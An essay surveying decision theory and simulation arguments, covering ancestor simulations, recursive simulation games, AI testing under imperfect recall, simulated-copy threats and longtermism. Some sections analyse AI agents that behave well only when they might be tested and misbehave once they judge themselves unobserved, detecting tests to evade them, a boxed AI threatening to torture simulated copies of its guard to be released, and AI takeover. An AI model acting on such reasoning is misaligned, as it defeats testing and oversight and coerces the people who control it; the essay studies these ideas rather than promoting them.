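An evidential decision theorist has to estimate how much evidence our decision gives about what other civilisations will decide. Neal has a formula for a similar question about strangers. Suppose your background knowledge is equivalent to having seen 2*a* people like you choose, with half choosing each option. Your own choice then raises your probability that the next person will choose the same way from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(4*a* + 2). We haven't seen any other civilisation make this decision, so *a* should be small. If *a* = 1, committing ourselves would raise the probability that another civilisation commits to 2/3, and refusing would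 lower it to 1/3.

Suppose your credence that a civilisation like ours is simulating us is 0.3, whatever we decide. Your chance of an afterlife is then 0.2 if we commit ourselves and 0.1 if we refuse. If the afterlife lasts 1,000 years, learning that we have committed ourselves rather than refused adds 100 years to each person's expected life.

One difficulty is that no individual makes this decision. If you already know that 70 per cent of your fellow citizens support the plan, your own vote tells you almost nothing more about civilisations like ours. The society as a whole might also learn most of what its decision would reveal about them just by noticing that it is inclined to agree. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, partly answers this by arguing that two people may share a way of deliberating, and neither can know where it leads before they have finished.

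A second difficulty is that kind people may be the least likely to run these simulations. A commenter on the first post objected that it would be cruel to recreate a world with so many unpleasant features just to make it indistinguishable from ours. Simulators who want people to have a thousand pleasant years can start with those years and leave out diseases like smallpox. If kind civilisations reason this way, hardly anyone in our position is living in one of their simulations, and our own kindness would then be poor evidence that we will have an afterlife.

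Suppose we and all the civilisations that reason like us adopt the rule "run ancestor simulations only to provide afterlives". This would create many people who have to live through history before reaching their afterlife. Someone who cares about all of them would prefer the rule "run pleasant simulations". Under that rule, people in our position get no afterlife, but nobody goes through our history a second time.

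The proposal is much better if civilisations will run ancestor simulations anyway, perhaps for research, because the only question is then whether to add an afterlife. Suppose a civilisation runs a thousand simulations, each with as many people as the civilisation has, and gives every simulated person a thousand-year afterlife. Suppose also that the burden on each citizen is equivalent to losing one year of life. For each citizen who bears that burden, a thousand simulated people gain a thousand years each. Under causal decision theory, adding the afterlives is the right choice for anyone who cares about the simulated people even slightly. Under evidential decision theory, the good news is a further reason to add them, and under policy-level reasoning, so is the possibility that we are among those who benefit.

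People who want an afterlife for themselves therefore have their strongest argument when someone else has already decided to run the simulations. The argument is for treating simulated people well, and the hope of being one of them strengthens it. Selfish people can accept it only if they are evidential decision theorists or can bind everyone in advance without knowing who will be simulated.

### Players who watch themselves play

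So far, only one party has run simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies players who watch simulations of each other. The players are computer programs, because we know how to simulate those accurately.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists who play once both defect and get 1 each.

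Suppose the players first watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. If the simulated players have no simulation to watch, a player who has watched one knows that they are real and that their opponent won't see their choice in time to react, so both defect as before.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated players the same machine. Each time players use it, it runs a simulation with probability p and otherwise makes them choose at once. Simulated players use it too, so there may be many layers of simulation. The innermost players choose first, the players one level up watch and then choose, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' choices earn anything, and every player cares only about what their real self gets.

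A player who has watched 12 simulations can't tell whether they are real or whether someone is watching them as a thirteenth. The chance that they are simulated is p, however many they have watched. Suppose both players follow a strict rule: cooperate, unless somebody has defected in a simulation you have watched, and in that case defect. If you keep to the rule, your real self gets 3. If you defect now, you get 5 if you are real. If you are simulated, the players above you see the defection and defect too, so your real self gets 1. Cooperating is at least as good if

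3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p

which means that p must be at least a half. If the machine refuses to simulate one time in a hundred, p is 0.99 and defecting is worth only 1.04.

The same sum appears in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma in which another round follows with probability p. A player who defects gains in that round but loses in later ones. Kovarik and colleagues prove that, for any game and any strategies, the players' expected payoffs are the same with the simulating machine as in the repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last.

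This result largely avoids two of the earlier disputes. When players choose, they know how many simulations they have watched, and no other version of them in the same run has watched that many, so thirders and one of the two main kinds of halfer agree about the chance of being simulated. The other kind of halfer still disagrees, because they give more weight to possible worlds in which they make fewer choices. A causal decision theorist also has an ordinary reason to cooperate, because defecting in a simulation makes the opponent, who sees it, defect later. The two players therefore don't have to be copies of each other or believe that their choices are linked in some non-causal way.

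However, the machine doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It allows the same patterns as a repeated game, including one where everybody always defects. One player could also exploit the other, for example by insisting on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. People have to hand their decision over to a program before the machine can be used, so Kovarik and colleagues expect them to do so only if it improves on what they would get without it. This makes disasters less likely, but it doesn't rule out unequal bargains, since these can still leave both sides better off than mutual defection.

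A known limit on the number of simulations also spoils cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the machine never runs more than three layers, a player who has watched three knows that they are real and defects. Players who have watched two can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same holds for players who have watched fewer. The limit doesn't spoil cooperation if the players are unsure enough about where it is. Base reality's computers are presumably finite, so we face a version of this problem, but nobody here could work out how many levels those computers allow.

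### Tests that nobody remembers

A tester can also simulate someone without being simulated in return. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model a tester who wants to know how an agent will behave before giving it real work. They have AI systems in mind, but the model would also fit a person who could be simulated.

On each occasion, the agent can act well or badly by the tester's standards. The tester may first run the agent through some number of simulated occasions, each of which the agent forgets. If it ever acts badly in a test, the tester rejects it and it gets nothing. If it passes every test, it faces a real occasion, where what it gets depends on whether it acts well or badly. The agent knows the testing plan but can't tell a test from a real occasion, so it has to follow the same policy in both.

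An agent that prefers to act well does so and passes. The tests have two effects on agents that prefer to act badly. They screen out those that often do so. For example, an agent that acts badly 30 per cent of the time has only a four per cent chance of passing nine tests. The tests also give agents that respond to incentives a reason to act well, since an agent that never passes a test never gets a chance to do what it wants.

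Suppose acting badly on the real occasion is worth 10 to the agent and acting well is worth 1, as in one of the paper's examples. To keep the arithmetic short, let there always be exactly n tests. If the agent acts well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

gⁿ × (10 − 9g)

The best g is 10n/(9(n + 1)), up to a maximum of 1. With one test the agent should act well 56 per cent of the time, with two tests 74 per cent, and with four tests 89 per cent. With nine or more, it should always act well.

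The agent's credence in being simulated explains why nine tests are enough. If the agent always passes, nine of its ten occasions are tests, so this credence should be 0.9. Acting badly would lose it 1 in a test and gain it 9 in reality, so the expected loss (0.9 × 1) equals the expected gain (0.1 × 9). With a tenth test, acting well has the higher expected value. If good conduct were worth nothing to the agent, no number of tests would make it behave well all the time, because it would lose nothing by failing.

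Tewolde and colleagues also allow for several kinds of test and several real occasions. An autonomous car, for example, might face tests in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. An agent may then behave perfectly in one setting because it hopes to misbehave in another, so good conduct in one kind of test does not always indicate good intentions.

As with Neal's three simulations, an agent that changes only one choice at a time can get stuck. If it expects to fail the other tests, it gains nothing by passing this one, so always acting badly is a stable policy for a causal decision theorist even though it earns zero. Reasoning about whole policies would find a better one, but the calculation can be very hard. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, a commercial program that searches for the best policy failed on all but small problems. Faster methods look for a policy that no single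 change would improve. They found the best policy in the reported cases where it was known, but the paper also includes a constructed problem where they all end up with a far worse one.

### Could the players tell the difference?

These results hold only if the simulated players cannot tell that they are simulated. If an agent could recognise a test, it would behave well in every test and do as it liked afterwards. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. They assume that the agent cannot tell a test from the real situation, which the tester has to ensure, and point out that the agent must also forget its earlier tests.

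Kovarik and colleagues answer two versions of the objection. One is that a simulation could never fool a conscious being, because simulated consciousness isn't real and a conscious being knows it is conscious. They reply that this can't help a program, because everything a program learns about its surroundings arrives as bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. Even if some advanced conscious AI could always tell whether it was simulated, many simpler programs can't, and those are enough for the results to apply.

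Neal has to take this version more seriously, because his choosers are human. If a simulation of you would have no experiences, you know that you are the real chooser, because you know that you have experiences. In that case, he thinks you should treat the simulation like any other method of sorting people and take both boxes.

The other version is that simulations will always contain some flaw that a capable agent could find. Kovarik and colleagues agree that this is a serious practical problem that probably gets worse the more the agent interacts with the world. They describe an easy case in which Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity, but only if the other gives too. Each hands a program to a trusted third party, Cecile, and authorises her to donate up to $100,000. The programs receive only a list of the amounts their simulated versions gave and reply with a number. If Cecile's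 computer has no security holes, neither program can tell which run decides the real donation. If the programs had to pay from Alice's and Bob's own bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' online systems.

Ordinary people are uncertain about more than these programs are. A program can know exactly how the machine works, how often it simulates and what the tester wants, and be unsure only whether it is being simulated. Kovarik and colleagues note that if we learned we were simulated, we would still have to ask who was doing it, how and why. The calculations in this section depend on those answers. A chooser who knows that the predictor puts in a million for taking one box can act on a credence of one in 1,001 that they are simulated, but most of us don't know how our simulators would respond to either choice.

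## Can someone move you by threatening or promising to simulate you?

A simulator who wanted something from you could tell you what will happen if you make each choice, so you wouldn't have to guess. Someone who isn't running your world could do the same by creating people whose experiences match yours and convincing you that they have done so or will.

### Dr. Evil's letter

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain in an impregnable base on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. The villain receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages. The force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup is reading the same letter and having exactly the same experiences. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well. Otherwise it will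 torture him.

Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he can't tell whether he is one. Suppose destroying the Earth is worth 10 to him and being tortured is worth −100. If he is a duplicate, Dup, he destroys nothing by refusing to surrender and is tortured for it. If his credence that he is Dup is one half, refusing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, compared with zero for surrendering. He should surrender if his credence is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A causal decision theorist would agree, because Dup's choice causes him to be tortured or spared.

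Elga argues that the credence should be exactly a half. In his argument, a man called Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and will duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up with the same experiences. Elga makes three claims about what someone who wakes up in this situation should believe:

- His credence in heads should be 0.1.
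- It should stay at 0.1 if he learns that he is Al, because the duplication happens either way.
- It should also stay at 0.1 if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

If learning that he is Al leaves heads at 0.1, "Al and tails" must be nine times as likely as "Al and heads". By the last claim, "duplicate and tails" is also nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and they add up to 0.9, so each has probability 0.45. "Al and heads" has a ninth of that, 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "duplicate and heads". His credence in being Al is then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

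Only the last claim is controversial. Elga defends it with a variation in which the experimenters let one person wake up and put the other into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be sure that the coin had landed heads, even if it had landed tails. Elga concludes that waking up gives that person no evidence about how the coin landed.

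This indifference principle applies only to people in the same possible world. It doesn't require you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person on Earth, because those possibilities belong to different possible worlds. Dr. Evil, by contrast, knows what his world contains and is unsure only which of two people in it he is.

### Is ignorance the same as even odds?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player faces a risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone wondering about the price of copper in twenty years has no such reason to choose any particular probability. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil is uncertain in this second way. Dr. Evil could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of probabilities, such as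 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly one half.

This also gives Weatherson a reply to the coma case. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. She can now infer that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Before she heard the news, she had good reason to give a two a probability of one sixth, but now her opinion about the die is as vague as her opinion about the horses. Similarly, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence in heads may become as vague as his credence about who he is. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) similarly object that Elga's reasoning about the coma case is justified only if we already accept indifference.

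Weatherson adds a case with infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil writes a serial number on each duplicate's left leg. He also makes them immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan can't see either number. If she learned that the left number was 57, indifference would require her to be certain that the right one was larger, because only finitely many of the possible numbers are 57 or less. If she learned the right number instead, she would have to be certain that the left one was larger. Weatherson thinks this counts strongly against indifference, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

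These are good reasons to doubt that the credence must be exactly a half, but they don't help Dr. Evil much. If his credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, refusing has an expected value of −12 at one end and −78 at the other, so he should still surrender. He can avoid that conclusion only if his range extends below 1/11. Weatherson allows a range as wide as 0 to 1, which would give Dr. Evil no guidance, but that is a strange state of mind for someone who has just learned from a reliable source that he has an exact duplicate.

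Elga is also uneasy about his conclusion because it means the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each of which has his experiences and will be tortured if it surrenders. With 300 of these brains, plus Evil and Dup, surrendering leads to torture in 300 of the 302 cases and refusing in only one. The force could respond with thousands of brains that it will torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of his own.

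### Does ignoring threats prevent them?

Armstrong describes a similar threat, in which an AI locked in a computer tells its guard that it will torture millions of simulated copies of the guard unless it is let out. A person who expects threats like this could adopt a policy of ignoring them all. If nobody ever gives in, someone who only wants compliance gains nothing by making threats.

Whether a policy of ignoring threats is wise depends on how many threats it prevents. Suppose you care about your copies as much as yourself, you lose 10 by giving in, and one copy loses 100 if a threat is carried out. If people who give in face a threat half the time, they lose 5 on average. Ignoring threats is better if it reduces the chance of facing one below 5 per cent, which means preventing more than nine threats in ten. If each threat is against a thousand copies, the policy has to prevent more than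 9,999 in 10,000. More copies therefore make the policy harder to defend, even if the threatener needs little extra computing power to run them.

Anyone who can create exact copies of you is unusually well placed to detect a policy of refusing, because they can run a copy first, see that it refuses, and not bother threatening you. But they might carry out the threat anyway to frighten other people, or because they enjoy it. The policy also has to be in place before the threat. Once the letter has arrived and Dup exists, a causal decision theorist in Dr. Evil's position surrenders, while someone who chooses between whole policies may refuse because the best policy includes refusing.

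An evidential decision theorist may pay a blackmailer even when paying can't prevent the harm. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes an all-knowing blackmailer who truthfully says that either you will send $100 or you have a lesion that will hurt you later, but not both. Paying would be evidence that you have no lesion, but it wouldn't remove one. Casper thinks you shouldn't pay, since the best policy wouldn't be open to this kind of extortion. Dr. Evil's case is harder because surrendering does protect Dup.

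The argument also depends heavily on the force being honest. In practice, anyone can write the letter without creating any copies. If you think only one such letter in a thousand comes from someone who could and would carry out the threat, and each real threat involves one copy, your chance of being a copy facing torture is at most about one in a thousand, far below the threshold of 1/11.

### From deterrence to rewards

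Rolf Nelson applied Elga's idea to artificial intelligence. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he discusses persuading a rogue AI that it might be in a simulation designed to deter hostile behaviour. He presents this only as a possible last line of defence, partly because the AI might destroy the world before it considered the simulation hypothesis. An AI that had not yet learned anything about the world could also rewrite itself to ignore threats, and anyone who simulated it would then find that deterrence didn't work. The AI would have much less reason to make itself ignore rewards.

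In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for the way simulators who might not exist could influence an AI. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has a reason to do what the simulators would reward, even if it is in base reality.

Bostrom extends this idea in his 2024 draft on the cosmic host, the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. If the host cannot reach a region, or chooses not to interfere with it, it could still influence people there by controlling other places they care about and basing what happens in those places on its predictions of how they behave. Some members of the host might also care about your behaviour only because others are modelling you and will respond to what they see.

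The host can influence people this way only if they know something about what it wants. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* infers that the host's norms probably favour cooperation and modesty. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum post, objects that the idea depends on assumptions that need better support, about what motivates advanced AIs and aliens and whether their thinking converges. The objection seems right, since a host whose members want incompatible things might have no shared norms to reward.

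Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) describes a more specific promise. Suppose humanity eventually builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and humans spread through much of the universe. They then run many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligent AI but will lose control of it. If a simulated AI takes over and leaves the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in their own world. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to live on. A real AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is one of the simulated ones, so it has a reason to spare us.

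The AI has to commit to the promise before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, because an AI that knew it was in base reality would have nothing to gain from the promise. Similarly, Bostrom suggests that the reasons people might have to follow cosmic norms could depend on ignorance that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

Matolcsi wants to avoid threats because he thinks it is wrong to make another agent's life as bad as possible, and because a clever AI might ignore them anyway. He argues that his offer isn't a threat, since the simulated AI would probably be glad to exist. That seems fair for the ten planets, but it is less clear for AIs that mainly want to survive. He would guarantee their survival if they handed power to a successor that shares human values, give them a 50 per cent chance if they only left humans alone, and at most 25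 per cent if they did neither. An AI that has just taken over might well see at least a 75 per cent chance of being switched off as a threat.

### When a promise is worth accepting

The threshold rule from the first section also applies to promises. Suppose a concession costs you c in base reality and earns you g in a simulation whose simulators keep their promise. If p is your credence that you are in such a simulation, conceding is worthwhile when

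p > c / (c + g)

If by conceding you give up a millionth of what is at stake in base reality, or gain a thousandth of that amount in a simulation, p must exceed 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³), or about 0.1 per cent. Suppose your credence in being simulated is 0.3, a tenth of simulated agents like you have simulators who made the promise, and a tenth of those simulators will keep it. Then p is 0.003, about three times the threshold. At Matolcsi's rate of one planet given up for ten received, p would have to exceed 1/11.

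The result depends on how little the simulators ask for. An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible would need a p of about 99.9 per cent before it gave up everything in exchange for a thousandth as much. Even by sparing one planet, it may lose more than that planet. If the people it spares have a one in a thousand chance of eventually taking everything it has, its expected loss is a thousandth of the total, and the threshold for p rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

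Delay could also mean losing resources, because distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources, even if aliens are competing for them. He thinks that if humanity succeeds, enough people would want to save their families that it would spend one part in ten million of its resources on rewards.

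An agent with bounded goals is much easier to influence. Bostrom notes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An agent that wants as many galaxies as possible would value the two equally. An AI that wants only to survive would lose little by handing over power if the new rulers protected it. Suppose its chance of surviving in base reality is 99 per cent if it hands over power and 100 per cent if it keeps power but leaves humans alone. Under Matolcsi's terms, handing over power raises its chance of surviving in a simulation from 50 to 100 per cent. It should then hand over power if its credence that it is in one of his simulations exceeds about 2 per cent.

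### Who pays for the rewards?

Running more simulations raises p, the probability that the AI is simulated, but it doesn't reduce the total reward needed to persuade an AI that values every extra planet equally. Imagine a thousand civilisations like ours, of which 100 keep control of their AI and 900 lose it. To persuade the 900 AIs to give up a planet each, the 100 successful civilisations have to give out more than 900 planets in total. Each could do its share by running one simulation with a reward of ten planets, or a thousand simulations with a reward of a hundredth of a planet in each. With a thousand simulations each, an AI would be more than 99 per cent confident that it was simulated, but it would expect a much smaller reward if it was.

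Such an AI's decision therefore depends on how often civilisations succeed and how much the successful ones offer. Nate Soares objects that our success or failure may already be nearly settled. If success depends on winning 75 even coin tosses, there are about 4 × 10²² failures for each success, and he thinks the survivors would struggle to secure even a single star for the losers. Matolcsi replies that we shouldn't count only worlds that branch off from our present, because civilisations that were similar to ours 200 years ago, some of them much better organised, could also make the promise. This is a reasonable answer, though nobody knows how many of them succeed. If each successful civilisation runs one simulation and offers Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, the promise fails when fewer than one in eleven civilisations succeed.

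Soares also objects that successful civilisations may want to spend their resources on something else. Once a civilisation knows it has succeeded, the rewards can't cause any AI elsewhere to spare anyone. Casper describes a smaller version of this problem. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $1 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, you receive $10, but only if the predictor found that you would have paid after tails. Being someone who pays is worth $4.50 on average, yet a causal decision theorist who sees tails keeps the dollar, just as a successful civilisation might keep its resources.

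Matolcsi says he will use part of his own share of the future, if he gets one, to keep the promise, and he encourages others to do the same. He intends his essay as evidence to a future AI that people in successful civilisations would keep such promises. It is some evidence, but making such a promise is much easier than keeping it. He also grants that anyone who wants the greatest total happiness would refuse, because each planet given to a simulated AI could have supported happy people. The promise therefore relies on people who care more about saving particular worlds than about total happiness, and who still do once they are safe.

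### Other simulators, other copies

The forum post *Our Reality* argues that our world is probably a simulation run by an AI that pursues its own goal and wants to know what rivals it will meet in space. Such an AI would simulate many species like ours to see what kinds of superintelligence they build. The post cites the suffering in our world as evidence, since human-like simulators would probably object to it. If this is right, the simulators might not reward anyone.

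But simulators like these would have little effect on an AI that had already taken over. *Our Reality* predicts that they would end the simulation around that point, because simulating a superintelligence could be dangerous. An AI that is still running long afterwards has evidence that it isn't in one of their simulations.

Rivals who reward the opposite behaviour are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, with a credence of 0.3 in being simulated, simulators who reward the concession need to outnumber those who reward refusal equally by only about a third of a percentage point. That margin is small, but we have no reliable way to estimate it. A rival could also offer a larger reward. Matolcsi considers an AI that conquers the universe, simulates its own early life many times, and grants success to every copy. This is the same strategy as Dr. Evil's plan to fill his base with brains.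 It would not help an AI that only wants more planets, since the AI would be rewarding itself with its own planets, but it might reassure one that mainly wants to survive.

A simulator also controls only some of the copies of you that have a given experience. Suppose a threatener will torture a thousand copies of you, but a million others with the same experiences live in base reality or in worlds run by somebody else. Your chance of being one of the thousand is then about 0.1 per cent, so a loss of 100 becomes an expected loss of about 0.1. In a very large universe, a single threatener might control only a tiny share of your copies. A promise that many civilisations keep has less of this weakness, because together they could control a substantial share.

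A commenter on *Our Reality* argues that you needn't care about most of your copies, because even an exact simulation of you can be irrelevant to your goals. This works for someone whose goals are all in base reality, but not for Dr. Evil, who wants to avoid being tortured wherever he is.

For most people, the difficulty is that nobody has made them an explicit threat or offer. Matolcsi thinks an AI that had just taken over would have a good guess about what its simulators wanted, but he finds no comparable guess for us. His best suggestion is ordinary morality, perhaps with some extra kindness towards the AIs we build, because their descendants might be the ones simulating us. Bostrom expects the simulation hypothesis to change little for people, but thinks it may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. The difference makes sense, because without a clear demand we can't tell which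 concession would earn the reward.

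## Should an altruist favour the near future?

Even if no simulator ever asks for anything, an altruist has to choose between giving money to people and animals alive now and spending it on improving the very distant future. Being simulated would affect the value of these two uses differently.

Many members of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, put the distant future first. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) describes strong longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is the key moral priority of our time. One influential argument for it, from a 2003 paper by Bostrom, is that an astronomical number of happy people could live in space if humanity settles it. Bostrom has given an estimate of 10⁵² people, which Tomasik repeats. That is about 10⁴² for each person alive today, so even a tiny improvement in future people's prospects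 seems to outweigh anything we could do for people now.

Tomasik calls the extreme view that helping someone today matters only because of its effects on the far future "far-future fanaticism". He says he probably believed something like this from about 2006 to 2013. In a 2016 essay, he argues that the possibility of simulations makes short-term help far more valuable than this view implies, though probably not valuable enough to take priority.

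### Only the originals have a long future

Tomasik compares two ways of reducing animal suffering. One is to replace lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there in the next few decades. The other is to spread the idea that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong, in the hope that civilisations millions of years from now will run fewer of them. For simplicity, he assumes that each act has only its intended effect. In reality, short-term acts also change the long term, which is one reason he doubts that any charity is 10³⁰ times better than another.

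The campaign can succeed only if our world has a long future. A simulated world probably doesn't have one, because simulating the settlement of space would take an enormous amount of computing power. Simulating a planet-sized computer, for example, would probably require a real one at least as big. But the gravel helps in any simulation that lasts a few decades and includes the insects.

To compare the two, Tomasik measures experience in years of typical human life and uses five quantities:

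- E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- N is the amount of experience in everything that a civilisation like ours will later compute, averaged over all such civilisations, including those that die out first.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a year of that future experience than a year of present experience. Future minds may feel things more intensely, and their experiences may be easier to control.
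- D is a discount for how much harder it is to influence the far future than the near future.
- F is the share of N that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage, whose inhabitants are about to colonise space.

For every E years of experience on an original planet, there are then FN years on simulated ones. Your chance of being on an original planet is E/(E + FN). If you are, a long-term effort is worth NTD, and if you aren't, Tomasik counts it as worth nothing. A short-term effort is worth E in both cases. Dividing the expected long-term value by the short-term value gives

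[E / (E + FN)] × NTD / E = TD / (E/N + F)

This form of the result also assumes that simulators simulate each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is. If they simulated humans disproportionately often, there would be more simulated copies of us, and short-term help would be worth more.

As N grows, the term E/N shrinks towards zero and the ratio levels off at TD/F, whereas a fanatic would expect it to grow without limit. The ratio levels off because a larger future also contains more simulations of its own past. Once N is large, doubling it doubles what the original people can influence but halves your chance of being one of them.

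Tomasik sees a similar pattern in replies to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. Hanson suggested that the more people a threat involves, the less likely you in particular are to control what happens to them. In a universe big enough for such threats to be real, an enormous number of people would hear false ones. The simulation argument gives a specific reason for the same kind of reduction in probability, since most people who believe they are at the start of a vast future would be wrong.

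### One copy or all of them

So far, you have asked how likely you are to be an original. You could instead ask what would happen if all your copies did the same thing, as in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory.

In Tomasik's small example, the average future contains 6.5 times as much experience as the present Earth, and there are three simulated Earths for each original. You have a one in four chance of being on the original, so the long-term effort is worth a quarter of 6.5TD, or about 1.6TD, compared with 1 for the short-term effort. If you instead choose for all four copies, the long-term effort is worth 6.5TD, because it succeeds only on the original, and the short-term effort is worth 4, because it works on every Earth. The ratio is again about 1.6TD.

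The first method divides the long-term value by four, and the second multiplies the short-term value by four. Tomasik gets the same ratio for simulated people who reason a little differently from the originals, as long as nobody can tell whether they are simulated or original.

The agreement matters because some people reject one of the methods. A causal decision theorist who thinks that copies choose independently can use the first, and someone who dislikes assigning probabilities to "which one am I?" can use the second. However, the methods agree here because the number of copies is known.

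### Ten million to one, or ten to one

Tomasik suggests values for T, D and F, and warns that other people's estimates may be very different. He sets most of the values higher than his middle guesses because he tries to estimate averages over the possibilities, and rare extreme cases can dominate those averages.

He sets D at 10⁻³ by multiplying two discounts. The first accounts for uncertainty about whether an act will help. You might be 75 per cent confident that an act will reduce wild-animal numbers in the short run, which leaves a net chance of 50 per cent after you subtract the 25 per cent chance that it does the opposite. For a far-future effect, you might be only 53 per cent confident, which leaves a net chance of 6 per cent. That is roughly a tenth of the short-run figure, so he sets the first discount at a tenth. The second discount, a hundredth, accounts for the possibility that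 later generations or artificial intelligences will override whatever we achieve.

He uses 10⁴ for T. If even 0.01 per cent of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours, that alone would raise the average intensity to about 10⁴ times ours.

Tomasik sets F at 10⁻⁶, supposing that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes into ancestor simulations and that one per cent of those cover our period. The first number could come from a 0.05 per cent chance that civilisations devote a fifth of their experience to such simulations. (A subheading in the 2016 paper misprints F as T.)

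With these values,

TD/F = 10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷

so a long-term effort is ten million times as valuable as a short-term one. The size of the future hardly affects this. If N is a thousand times E, the ratio is about 10,000. At a million times it is five million, and at a billion times it is already within 0.1 per cent of ten million. If nearly all civilisations die out before they colonise space, N may be small enough to lower the ratio, because the expected far future is then less valuable too.

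The table shows what happens when we change the guesses.

| T | D | F | Long-term value divided by short-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000,000 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 0.001 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

In the second row, long-term effects are a hundred times harder to achieve and simulations of our period are ten thousand times more common. Together, these changes reduce the advantage of the long term from a factor of ten million to a factor of ten. The fourth row also removes the extremely intense experiences, which gives the near future the advantage by a factor of a thousand. None of these rows looks absurd. Tomasik says F could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵.

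F can't exceed 1, though, because simulations of our period can't contain more experience than everything civilisations compute. With Tomasik's T and D, TD is 10, so the long term would matter about ten times as much as the near future even if civilisations only ran simulations of us. The near future can matter more only if F is above TD, which requires TD to be below 1. An altruist who wants to settle the question should therefore spend less time on how many simulations there are and more on whether anyone can reliably influence events a million years away.

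D also depends on the kind of long-term work. Tomasik cares mainly about preventing suffering and would probably prefer that nobody colonise space, so he has in mind work to make the future less bad. He notes that people who want to prevent human extinction may need a smaller discount, because later generations can't undo humanity's earlier survival the way they can abandon our values. Dropping the factor of a hundred raises the ratio to a billion. But he also quotes the philosopher Pablo Stafforini, who points out that extinction is less serious if our descendants might have run ancestor simulations, since we may be in one that was never going to have a long future.

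### Should you act like Napoleon?

A simpler answer is that you should act as if you were in base reality, because your choices there could affect the whole future, while they matter little if you are simulated. Tomasik quotes a version from Michael Vassar, who said that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even though everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution. If you happen to be right, your actions matter a great deal.

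This advice relies on letting a small chance of enormous value outweigh a near certainty of modest value, which philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it leads to severe problems. For example, your ranking of two options might have to depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option affects. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither this argument nor a related one persuasive. But even someone who accepts fanaticism needs to know which option has the enormous value, and the Napoleon advice assumes that only the long-term one does.

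Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, Napoleon is the only person who thinks he is Napoleon. In the other, a billion patients also think they are Napoleon, and all of them reason exactly as he does. Acting like Napoleon saves ten million lives if you are Napoleon and does nothing otherwise. You could instead save the life of the person next to you, whoever you are.

If you treat yourself as one person and reason like a halfer, your chance of being Napoleon is slightly above a half. Acting like him then saves about five million lives in expectation, while helping the person next to you saves one. If you choose for everyone who reasons as you do, acting like Napoleon saves ten million lives, because there is one Napoleon in either case. Helping the person next to you saves about 500 million on average, 50 times as many, because half the time a billion patients do the same.

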